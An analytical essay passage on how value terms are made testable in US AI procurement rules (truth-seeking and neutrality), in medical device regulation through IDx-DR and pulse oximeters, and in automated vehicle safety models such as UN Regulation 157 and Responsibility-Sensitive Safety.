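While the military was revising "responsible", the White House added two more value terms to federal contracts. President Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires large language models bought by agencies to follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking is a requirement on the models, which "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The neutrality principle also restricts developers, who "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

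A tester can check the first principle. For example, a buyer could write 500 questions that the evidence doesn't settle and require the model to express uncertainty on at least 90% of them. The buyer would also need a matching set of settled questions to catch a model that expressed uncertainty about everything.

The second principle depends on the developer's intention. Testers might find that a model favours one party, but they can't tell from its answers whether the developer intended this or it came from the training data. The right evidence is about what the developers did, and most of it will come from them. The principle also requires that models not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", which raises the problem of how to measure neutrality.

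In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told agencies how to apply the order. This memo, M-26-04, sets what it calls a "minimum threshold", but the threshold is for documents. Agencies must request four things:

- the developer's policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card
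- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be a general inbox.

A model that invents historical facts could come with all four. Agencies may ask for more if the planned use, such as a public chatbot, calls for it. The additional items include the instructions developers give the model behind the scenes, what its filters block, any training done abroad, and changes made to comply with foreign regulations. An agency can also ask for the vendor's own results from bias and accuracy tests and an explanation of how it ran them.

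Test results are the most useful of these, but Vought doesn't specify a test or a passing score. Since tests of political bias can give different results for the same model, a vendor could submit whichever result it preferred. A buyer comparing two models could avoid this by choosing the test and running it on both. The memo lists tools for comparing models among the things an agency can ask about, but doesn't require anyone to use them.

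*In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that the guidance prohibits no particular model and only requires vendors to provide information. This slightly understates the guidance, because Vought also tells agencies to use the information to determine whether a model complies, and to make the requirements "material" to eligibility and payment. This supports ending a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. But the agency must first identify the violation, and without a criterion it would probably have to argue from individual answers that users reported.

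The memo applies to the military departments but exempts national security systems. Vought still encourages agencies to apply it to those systems where practicable, and the memo refers agencies to the Pathway and Directive 3000.09 for AI in them. The memo will expire in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

The Pentagon put the principles into its own purchasing on 20 October 2026. In a memo that Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes, the official in charge of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, stated that compliance is mandatory and attached three templates:

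| Template | Who uses it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum | The office that needs the AI | Selects which transparency requirements apply |
| Solicitation language | Vendors preparing a bid | Specifies the documents they must provide to show compliance |
| Contract language | Both parties | Puts the principles into the statement of work |

The templates also encourage contracting staff to define key terms, which is better than using "neutral" without a definition. But each part of the department can adapt the wording to its own purchase and level of risk, so the army and the navy could buy the same model under different definitions of truth-seeking. That would be reasonable if their uses differed. Vought gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which truthfulness matters more than neutrality. But if both services bought an ordinary office assistant,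 the difference would only reflect who wrote the contract.

One of the required documents, the acceptable use policy, is in tension with the January strategy. The policy sets out which uses a developer considers appropriate and inappropriate, and OMB counts it as part of the evidence of compliance. But a military buyer who wants a model without restrictions on lawful use could treat it as a reason to reject the bid or renegotiate its terms.

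Supporters see the principles as a matter of public trust. The Department of Energy (2026) tells its contracting staff that the aim is to keep government AI neutral and nonpartisan and so protect the credibility of institutions. This is a fair concern when a few models may draft documents for many agencies. Asking for documents also has practical advantages over setting a score. Small vendors and resellers can bid without running large tests, and agencies can avoid demanding secrets such as a model's weights, as Vought advises where practicable.

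In August 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of the General Services Administration's similar clause for civilian contracts. Their complaints included the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. A vendor has good reason to worry about a term that affects payment if it can't test beforehand whether its product complies.

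Some contracting teams will probably write good tests for these terms that others could copy, but the Defense Department has no routine way to share them. In a separate review of AI purchasing, GAO found that officials at the department and three other agencies weren't prepared to collect lessons learned, such as useful contract terms on testing, because their policies didn't require it.

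## Medical devices: acceptable risk, clinical endpoints and patient groups

US law requires reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe and effective. "Safe" and "effective" are value terms, but manufacturers had a routine for turning them into testable requirements long before they used AI. They replace "safe" with "acceptable risk", because no device is completely safe, and they replace "effective" with a result that a clinical trial can measure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether to authorise the device.

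### Who decides what risk is acceptable

The international standard ISO 14971 (2019) defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, as ISO (2026) explains in guidance on applying the standard to machine learning. The manufacturer starts by working out how each harm could happen, for example with a hypothetical program that checks photos of the retina for damage caused by diabetes.

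| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A possible source of harm | A wrong "no disease" result |
| Hazardous situation | Circumstances that expose someone to the hazard | A patient with the disease goes home without a referral |
| Harm | Injury, or damage to health, property or the environment | The patient loses some sight because treatment starts late |

Suppose clinics use the program on 100,000 patients, of whom 20,000 have the disease. It misses 10% of them, or 2,000 people, and 1 in 100 of those loses some sight before the next examination, which makes 20 serious harms. The manufacturer then adds risk controls and estimates the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains. Here are three risks, judged by two companies with different policies. Company A accepts up to 5 serious harms of each kind per 100,000 patients, and company B accepts up to 2. Both accept up to 10,000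 minor harms.

| Hazardous situation | Severity | Harms before control | Control | Harms after control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program misses the disease | Serious | 20 | Clinic books a repeat test within a year | 4 | A accepts, B doesn't |
| The server returns another patient's result | Serious | 5 | Program checks the patient number | Under 1 | Both accept |
| A healthy patient gets a false alarm and an unnecessary examination | Minor | 8,000 | Program asks for new photos if the result is borderline | 5,000 | Both accept |

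Two manufacturers can follow ISO 14971, calculate the same risk for a device and still disagree about whether it is acceptable, because the standard doesn't set a limit. It requires each manufacturer's top management to define and document a policy for setting the criteria for acceptable risk. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, gives sample policies. One prohibits any risk of catastrophic harm, such as death, which could keep some devices off the market. Another treats risks that cause no measurable harm as generally acceptable.

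Company B's rejection isn't necessarily final, because ISO 14971 lets it weigh the first risk against the device's benefits if it has no practicable way to reduce that risk further. With no screening at all, the disease would go unnoticed in all 20,000 patients, and at the same rate of 1 in 100, 200 of them would lose some sight, compared with four with the device. But if these patients would otherwise have seen a specialist who misses fewer cases, the program might do more harm than good. The benefit-risk judgement therefore depends on what the company assumes would happen without the device.

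The company must also judge all the residual risks together, since 20 risks of four serious harms each would add up to 80. The company first decides what risk is acceptable, but it has to persuade the FDA that its decision is reasonable. The FDA makes its own benefit-risk judgement before authorising a new type of device. *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) guides FDA reviewers in making that judgement.

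For three years, the main guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning was AAMI TIR 34971 (2023), from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation. According to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), its successor, ISO/TS 24971-2, came out in June 2026 and builds on it. The new specification adds no requirements to ISO 14971, but it helps manufacturers look for problems such as biased training data, or a model that fits its training data so closely that it fails on new patients. The final draft has no extra machine learning guidance for the clause on management's responsibilities, which include the policy on acceptable risk.

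ISO usefully advises testers to set the model's acceptance criteria at the start of development, because otherwise the test results could influence the choice of criteria. It also distinguishes these criteria from the criteria for acceptable risk. A model could meet a requirement to detect 90% of cases and still carry an unacceptable risk, for example if the patients it missed were those closest to going blind.

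### From a hazard to a software test

Two further standards help manufacturers check that their risk controls work. IEC 62304 covers the software. It sorts software into three classes by the worst harm it could contribute to (no injury, non-serious injury, or serious injury and death) and demands more work for the higher classes. Developers write the risk controls into the software requirements, test each requirement against pass/fail criteria, and record the links. For the mixed-up results in the table above, the chain might look like this:

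| Link | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazardous situation | A clinic receives another patient's result |
| Software cause | The server attaches the result to the wrong record |
| Requirement | The program shall display a result only if its patient number matches the number the clinic sent |
| Test | Send 1,000 results with the wrong number |
| Pass | The program displays none of them |

Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's summary of its 2018 decision on IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease. The manufacturer, IDx, gave the FDA a hazard analysis, a traceability record and test protocols with pass/fail criteria for the individual units, their integration and the whole system.

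This approach works less well inside a trained model. An engineer can find the code that compares two patient numbers, but no line of code corresponds to "detect the disease". The requirement can still be linked to a test, but the test has to be statistical, and the engineer won't know from a failure what to repair.

The other standard, IEC 62366-1, makes "usable" testable through use errors, which an observer can record. A use error is an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The manufacturer lists the tasks in which an error could cause harm, watches representative users attempt them and investigates why errors occur. It does this during design to improve the product and again at the end to evaluate the finished version. The standard sets no permitted number of errors, so the acceptable number also depends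 on the manufacturer's judgement of risk.

For IDx-DR, the critical task was taking four good photos of a patient's eyes. IDx recruited clinic staff who had never photographed an eye and trained them for four hours. It aimed for them to get four usable photos from at least 80% of the patients who completed the procedure, and they managed 96%. This is a good test of photography, but a clinician could also misinterpret the result, for example by taking "not detected" to mean that the eyes are healthy, even though the program doesn't look for conditions such as glaucoma. The FDA relied on training, the manual and warnings in the labelling to prevent such errors.

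### "Effective" as a trial result

IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. "Autonomous" means that no clinician has to interpret the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of IDx-DR on people with diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease.

They first had to define what the program should detect. They chose "more than mild" disease, meaning level 35 or higher on an established severity scale, or swelling at the centre of the retina, in at least one eye. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded separate, wider photographs without seeing the program's answers, and the majority decided.

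The team enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites in 2017. It chose two endpoints in advance: sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the program detects, and specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative. For each endpoint, the team set a minimum that the trial had to show the program exceeded, and a higher target.

| Endpoint | Floor | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
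|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The program comfortably cleared both required floors. It also beat both targets, but its true sensitivity could still be below 85%, because the confidence interval starts at 81.8%. A buyer who wanted to be sure that sensitivity was at least 85% would need a larger trial or a better result.

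The published reasons for the numbers are brief. Abràmoff and colleagues write that they discussed the targets with the FDA and based them on the expected number of participants and regulatory requirements. They also cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases. The 75% floor is slightly above the best of these, though the paper doesn't give that as the reason. Abràmoff and colleagues treat sensitivity as a matter of patient safety, because a missed patient may go untreated. A false alarm leads only to an examination by an eye specialist, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway. This argument supports a stricter target for sensitivity, but it doesn't explain why 85% is enough. The FDA's summary doesn't record what patients thought.

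IDx paid for the trial, so the safeguards matter. Another company locked the software before the trial began and gave IDx no access to it or the results until the end. The team had also planned for problems with the data. Halfway through, it began recruiting people with high blood sugar to find enough cases, and it adjusted the specificity figure to allow for this. It could analyse only 819 of the 892 people who completed the procedures. When it assumed that the program was wrong about all 40 people who had no expert grading, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, still above the minimum.

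An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory collection of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop of about ten points in this test to novice photographers, a more demanding reference standard and a less selective group of patients.

The definition of the disease also affected the result. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which specialists graded the same patients by two sets of criteria. IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% by the first set and 68% by the second. If the required minimum had been 75%, it would have passed by the first and failed by the second.

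Even a perfect score would not show that the program saves anyone's sight, because the endpoints did not include whether the people it referred saw a specialist or received treatment. Each participant had the program's test and the expert photographs in one visit. Sensitivity is a reasonable substitute because doctors already have strong evidence that early treatment helps. It would be a much weaker substitute for a disease without a good treatment.

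The FDA's regulation for this type of software requires clinical tests of sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals, but doesn't hold later products to 85% or any other minimum. The FDA calls rules of this kind special controls. On 30 November 2026, it published them for two more types of software, which it had first classified in December 2023, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). One analyses images from a camera that the patient swallows, and its controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.

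Later eye-disease programs had different criteria. A 2022 version of IDx-DR mainly had to perform comparably to the earlier version, according to Innolitics. This is simpler than justifying a new threshold, but if every version may be slightly worse than the last, several acceptable updates could add up to an unacceptable decline. Another program narrowly missed its preset goal for specificity when it used two images per eye. According to Innolitics's summary of the clearance document, the shortfall involved no risk because sensitivity was high. That may be a sensible medical judgement, but it means the preset goal wasn't a strict pass mark. High sensitivity also doesn't protect healthy people from false alarms.

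### "Equitable" as results for each group of patients

A device can pass its trial and still work badly for some patients. For example, pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, can miss low oxygen levels in people with darker skin. Suppose an oximeter reads 1 percentage point too high for 120 people with lighter skin and 4 points too high for 30 people with darker skin. Its average error is 1.6 points, so it would meet a requirement for an average error below 2. But a person with darker skin whose true level was 88% would get a reading of 92%, and staff might not give them oxygen.

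In January 2025, the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) proposed a test that would make differences in performance across skin tones easier to see. According to Healthcare Dive, the draft recommends a study of at least 150 people in three skin-tone groups. Testers would assess skin tone with the Monk scale, a chart of ten shades, and an objective measurement. This turns "works for everyone" into a stated population and a way of assigning people to groups. The FDA adds that a device that passed could carry a prominent label saying it performs comparably across skin tones.

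Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports that Michael Lipnick and colleagues, writing in JAMA, called the FDA's draft pulse oximetry guidance a great step forward but warned that it could have unintended negative consequences if it isn't refined. The FDA still hasn't finalised the draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists it among the agency's second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

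The older guidance, from 2013, already recommended including people with darker skin, but it wasn't binding. Researchers at Johns Hopkins searched the FDA's public summaries of oximeters for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the guidance. Even a summary that mentioned skin colour could do so without giving any results.

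The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, dated 7 January 2025 (The National Law Review, *FDA Dumps Trio of Device-Related Guidances Prior to Administration Change*), extends this approach to AI. It recommends that manufacturers report performance for relevant groups, for example by age, sex, race and ethnicity, but doesn't set a maximum performance gap between them. The draft has no force while the final version is pending. The FDA gave the final version second-tier priority for fiscal 2026, and Taylor reports that it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027.

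Published results for patient groups remain rare:

- *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 95.5% of devices did not report the demographics of the patients in their studies, and 91.3% reported no assessment of bias.
- *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Only 15.5% of their summaries reported race or ethnicity.
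- *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) examined products approved in Japan. None gave results by age, sex or ethnicity.
- *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026), a review by a single author, concludes that developers of radiology products often don't disclose patients' age, sex and race in the first place.

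These studies mostly cover public information. Manufacturers may have given regulators more than appears in a summary, as the 2025 study acknowledges. But a hospital that wants an equitable device usually has only the public documents, and it can't check a requirement about older patients if nobody has published results for them. Patient groups defined by scanner matter too, along with those defined by age, sex and ethnicity. In the Japanese review, one program found 69% of lung nodules on one manufacturer's scanners and 65% on another's, so patients' results could depend on which scanner their hospital had bought.

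The IDx-DR trial found no significant effect of age, sex, race or ethnicity on sensitivity, and the only significant effect on specificity was better performance in people over 65. This is reassuring for large groups but provides almost no evidence about small ones. Only 12 people in the analysis were Asian, and about three of them would have had the disease if they had it at the average rate. "No significant difference" is also a poor acceptance criterion, because a smaller trial is more likely to pass. It would be better to require a minimum sensitivity in every group, with enough patients in each to measure it. Groups with different rates of disease could still differ on other fairness measures.

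Sensitivity also leaves out people who get no usable result. Of the 265 Black participants who completed the procedures, 34 (13%) were missing from the analysis, compared with 34 of 557 white participants (6%). Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race between the people they could analyse and those they couldn't. But if the true rates for Black and white participants were equal, a gap this large would appear in only about 1 in 1,000 trials. Some people were missing because they lacked an expert grading, so the program wasn't responsible for every missing result. Still, a hospital that wants equal access to screening should also limit how many people in each group get no result.

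### Criteria for the next version

IDx locked its software for the trial, but manufacturers want to retrain models as they collect more data. A new version could perform better overall but worse for some patients. Asking the FDA to review every update would be slow, and letting manufacturers approve their own updates would make the original trial less relevant with each one.

In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a device, how it will carry out and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

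For the imaginary eye program, a plan might allow retraining on new photos if the new version meets these criteria on 4,000 patients whose photos nobody used in training:

| Measure | Minimum for release |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all patients | 87% |
| Sensitivity, each age and ethnic group | 83% |
| Specificity, all patients | 88% |

A version that detected 91% of cases overall but only 79% in people over 75 would fail, because the minimum for each patient group was 83%. The manufacturer couldn't lower that minimum to 78% after seeing the result, because the FDA had already agreed to it. If the manufacturer wanted the program to detect glaucoma as well, it would need a new submission.

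The plan also needs a rule about repeated attempts. If a manufacturer retrains the model 20 times and tests every version on the same 4,000 patients, one version may pass by luck. Fresh test data for each release would largely solve this, but it costs money. Only 16.7% of the devices authorised in 2024 reported such a plan, though the FDA hadn't yet issued its August 2025 guidance.

### Consent, dignity and access

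Participants in the IDx-DR trial gave written consent to take part in research, but the FDA's special controls for the product don't require clinics to ask later patients whether they want a computer to diagnose them. A clinic could add that requirement and check its records for signatures, but a signature doesn't show that the patient understood or felt free to refuse. Dignity is even harder to test. A patient who learns from a printout that they may go blind may have received poor care even if the result is accurate, and none of the trial's endpoints measure that.

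Ethical principles influenced IDx-DR's development. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, Abramoff, Tobey and Char describe using them to write evaluation rules for the trial and the product's later use. They also hold that the creator of an autonomous AI assumes medical liability for it. Accountability in this sense is one of the easier values to turn into a testable requirement, because a lawyer can check for it in a contract. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls accepting liability this way innovative but exceptional.

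A large part of the case for the product was that it would improve access to care. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should, and a test at the family doctor's could reach more of them. The FDA counted this as a potential benefit. But the trial enrolled people who were already at a clinic and willing to take part, so it couldn't measure whether more people would get tested or whether those with a positive result could afford a specialist. To find out, health systems would have to compare examination and treatment rates in clinics with and without the product.

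### Devices that can say anything

IDx-DR reports that it detected the disease, that it didn't, or that the photos weren't good enough. Testers can compare each answer with the experts' and count the errors. A medical chatbot based on a language model accepts any question and may answer the same one differently each time. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports the FDA's concern that traditional evaluation methods may not cover such behaviour. According to its abstract, ISO's new guidance doesn't apply to devices that use language models or other generative AI.

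A tester can still write a testable requirement for part of what a medical chatbot does. One that advises people with diabetes might have to recommend urgent care in at least 99% of 500 described emergencies, with ten attempts at each because its answers vary. The buyer would also need to limit how often it recommends urgent care for harmless complaints. But real patients leave out important symptoms, mention them only several messages in, or ask whether they can wait until Monday. A good score on the 500 descriptions is useful evidence of how the chatbot will handle such conversations, but much weaker evidence than a trial with real patients.

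In August 2026, the FDA asked for public comments on how to evaluate such devices. Its discussion paper contains 26 questions and isn't guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). One idea in the discussion paper is a competency-based approach, in which developers would show that a device has the skills its job requires. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice, and the FDA plans to draft guidance during fiscal 2027.

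Medical schools and licensing boards already judge doctors partly by competency, since nobody can test a doctor on every possible patient. They can rely on a sample of questions because a person who reasons well about 200 cases will probably reason well about the next one. But a language model may have seen similar questions in training, and it can answer a hard question correctly and then fail an easier one. Developers who want to use competency tests will therefore need clinical trials to show that scores predict performance with real patients.

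## Road vehicles: numerical models of careful driving

Driving examiners judge learners by watching them drive for less than an hour, and they can recognise careful driving without defining it in numbers. Authorities that approve automated vehicles need a more exact definition because they have to decide which crashes count against the system. One approach is to compare the system with a simulated careful human driver. Another is to write formulas for the distances a careful vehicle keeps.

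### The simulated driver in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorway-type roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The 2023 text allows speeds up to 130 km/h, up from 60 km/h in the original version. Under the regulation, an active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Some crashes are unavoidable, such as when another car swerves across one metre ahead, so testers need to know which ones are preventable.

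The test in UN Regulation 157 is whether a competent and careful human driver would have avoided the crash. British law and UN Regulation 185 also use this comparison. An annex to Regulation 157 contains two computer models of such a driver and applies them to three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. A crash counts as preventable if the simulated driver avoids it.

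The driver in "performance model 1" can brake but not steer. In a cut-in, it works like this:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Notices the other car moving over | When the car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane |
| Judges the risk | Takes 0.4 s |
| Moves from judgement to braking | Takes another 0.75 s |
| Reaches full braking | Takes another 0.6 s, up to 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²) |
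| Sees a danger of collision | Only if the time to collision is 2 s or less |

The time to collision is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which it is closing.

Suppose an automated car is driving at 60 km/h past a queue moving at 24 km/h, and a car pulls out of the queue at a steady speed. The gap between them closes by 10 metres per second. The simulated driver begins to brake 1.15 seconds after the other car leaves the 0.375 m zone, by which time the gap has shrunk by 11.5 metres. The gap shrinks by about another 9.5 metres while the simulated driver slows to the other car's speed.

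| | Gap of 25 m | Gap of 18 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when braking begins | 13.5 m | 6.5 m |
| Time to collision at that moment | 1.35 s | 0.65 s |
| Distance needed to match speeds | 9.5 m | 9.5 m |
| Result | Stops closing with 4 m to spare | Hits the other car |
| Verdict | Preventable | Unpreventable |

An automated system fails by this standard if it crashes from more than about 21 metres. A crash from 18 metres could still breach the regulation, which also requires a system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. A computer that reacts faster than a person might manage that from 18 metres.

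The main text has its own formula for cut-ins. If the other car's movement has been visible for long enough, the system must avoid a crash whenever the time to collision is more than the closing speed divided by 12 m/s², plus 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this comes to 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The formula in effect describes a driver who reacts within 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². Testers apply it when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The simulated driver starts to react earlier than this, so the two methods can give different results in a borderline case. The formula is binding, whereas the annex says only that "guidance can be taken" from its models.

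"Performance model 2" (the Fuzzy Safety Model) represents a driver who anticipates trouble. It uses fuzzy logic to give the situation two scores between 0 and 1. The first rises when the gap becomes too short for comfortable braking, and the second rises when a crash is imminent. If only the first score is above zero, the driver brakes at that score times 4 m/s², so a score of 0.5 means gentle braking at 2 m/s². If the second score is above zero, braking increases with that score from 4 m/s² to a maximum of 6 m/s².

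### How the models compare with real drivers

*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas et al., 2022) compares the Fuzzy Safety Model with three other models on real motorway traffic. It reports that the Fuzzy Safety Model was the best of the four at classifying situations, and that anticipation greatly reduces the number of unpreventable crashes. Anticipation therefore makes the requirement stricter, because a system has to avoid every crash that counts as preventable. But Mattas and colleagues were testing their own model, and ordinary traffic contains few emergencies.

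*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both of the regulation's models on 38 near-crashes recorded in a US study of volunteers driving cars with cameras and radar. In each near-crash, another car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed each event without the volunteer's braking and let each model respond instead. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

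| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Timing compared with the volunteers | Later in 27 events | Earlier in 28 events |
| Median difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Model 1 crashed when the other car moved sideways quickly, because it always responds 1.15 seconds after the car leaves the 0.375 m zone, however urgent the situation is. Model 2 predicts where the other car is heading, so it can respond to a slight drift that most drivers would ignore. In one event it braked for a car two lanes away.

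Because of these errors, a regulator using model 1 for approval could excuse an automated system for a crash that ordinary drivers avoided. A regulator using model 2 could fail a system for a crash that no careful human could have prevented, because the model had started braking seconds earlier in response to a harmless drift. A standard stricter than careful human driving might still be good for safety, but regulators should then justify it as a standard for machines.

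The study is decent evidence that model 1 is too slow for sudden cut-ins. The volunteers' perfect record is partly due to the choice of near-crashes, but only three of the 685 events in the original selection were crashes, so this probably made little difference. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was closer to average than to "competent and careful". If so, a careful model should have reacted sooner than these drivers did. The study doesn't cover the regulation's other two situations.

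A regulator could also base its limits on the recorded behaviour of many real drivers instead of one simulated driver. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) sorts cut-ins into five levels by how hard the following car must brake, compared with how hard people brake in recorded traffic. The top level, "infeasible", covers cut-ins that require harder braking than any driver in the data achieved. Someone still has to decide which of the lower levels a careful driver should be able to handle.

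### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Three researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driving technology, took the second approach. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the duty of care in tort law, the duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. They don't try to guarantee that a vehicle will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. Their aim is that it should never cause one. They call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and base it on five common-sense rules:

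1. Don't run into the vehicle in front.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Don't insist on right of way when another road user fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Prevent any crash that you can prevent without causing a different one.

For the first rule, they imagine that the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes some time to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating during that time. Then it brakes until it stops. The smallest safe distance, d, is the distance the rear car covers minus the distance the front car covers:

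d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v₁, v₂ | Speeds of the rear car and the front car |
| ρ | The rear car's response time |
| a | The most the rear car might accelerate during that time |
| b₁ | The least braking the rear car will then apply |
| b₂ | The most braking the front car is assumed to apply |

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², front braking of up to 8 m/s² and rear braking of at least 4 m/s². The four terms are 20, 1.5, 66.1 and 25, so the safe distance is 20 + 1.5 + 66.1 − 25, or about 63 metres. Other assumptions give different distances:

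| Assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 63 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 41 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 68 m |
| Rear car responds in 0.5 s | 43 m |

When the distance falls below d, RSS defines the situation as dangerous, and the rear car must begin braking within the response time. Like a SLEEC rule, this requirement has a trigger, a response and a time limit. If the rear car obeys the rule and the assumptions hold, it can't hit the front car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this with a machine-checked proof for cars travelling one behind the other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that if every road user followed all the RSS rules, there would be no collisions.

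The proof works equally well for 63 metres and 41 metres, so a regulator can't use it to decide which distance is careful. With cars 4.5 metres long, a lane could carry about 1,070 cars an hour at the longer distance and 1,600 at the shorter. But if a car keeps 41 metres and a wet road limits its braking to 4 m/s², in the worst case it would hit the stopped car ahead at about 48 km/h. Choosing the braking figure therefore means choosing how much risk to accept in return for moving more traffic.

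Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the values. If the formula assumed that the front car could brake infinitely hard, it would treat every moving car ahead as stationary, and traffic couldn't flow normally. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends RSS on similar grounds. It argues that assuming every car ahead can brake like a race car would be impractical, so the parameters should strike a "culturally sensitive balance" between safety and usefulness. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) likewise says that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

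### What IEEE 2846 leaves open

The standard IEEE 2846-2022 lists, for a set of common situations, what developers must make assumptions about when they model other road users. When their vehicle follows another, they must assume a maximum for how hard the road user ahead can brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the list includes walking speed, response time and how quickly the person can change direction. In slides about the draft standard, IEEE (2022) gives these limits as symbols without values.

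This lets a buyer check whether a supplier has considered pedestrians who change direction, and compare two suppliers' figures. But two suppliers could use very different numbers and both conform. The draft defined "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence", but didn't specify how high the rate must be. It also set no pass/fail criteria for individual scenarios.

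The choice of values strongly affects how a car drives. The slides list maximum pedestrian speeds from earlier research, including 1.8 m/s for walking, 4.6 m/s for a jaywalker and 12.4 m/s for running, about a champion sprinter's top speed. A person 3 metres from a car's path would reach it in 1.7 seconds at 1.8 m/s and 0.65 seconds at 4.6 m/s. A car at 50 km/h travels 23 metres in the first case and only 9 in the second, so a developer who assumed that everyone walks would have the car slow down much later.

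Some regulators have fixed individual values. According to the slides, German rules allow developers to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* helps developers choose values for the setting, such as the type of road, but complying with it doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe.

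### Does keeping to the formula make a vehicle blameless?

RSS defines a road user as responsible for a crash if it broke the rules for responding to a dangerous situation, so a vehicle that followed the rules is never responsible. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as one interpretation of the duty of care and note that courts clarify that duty over time. A manufacturer could use compliance as evidence, but a judge would still have to decide whether the interpretation was reasonable.

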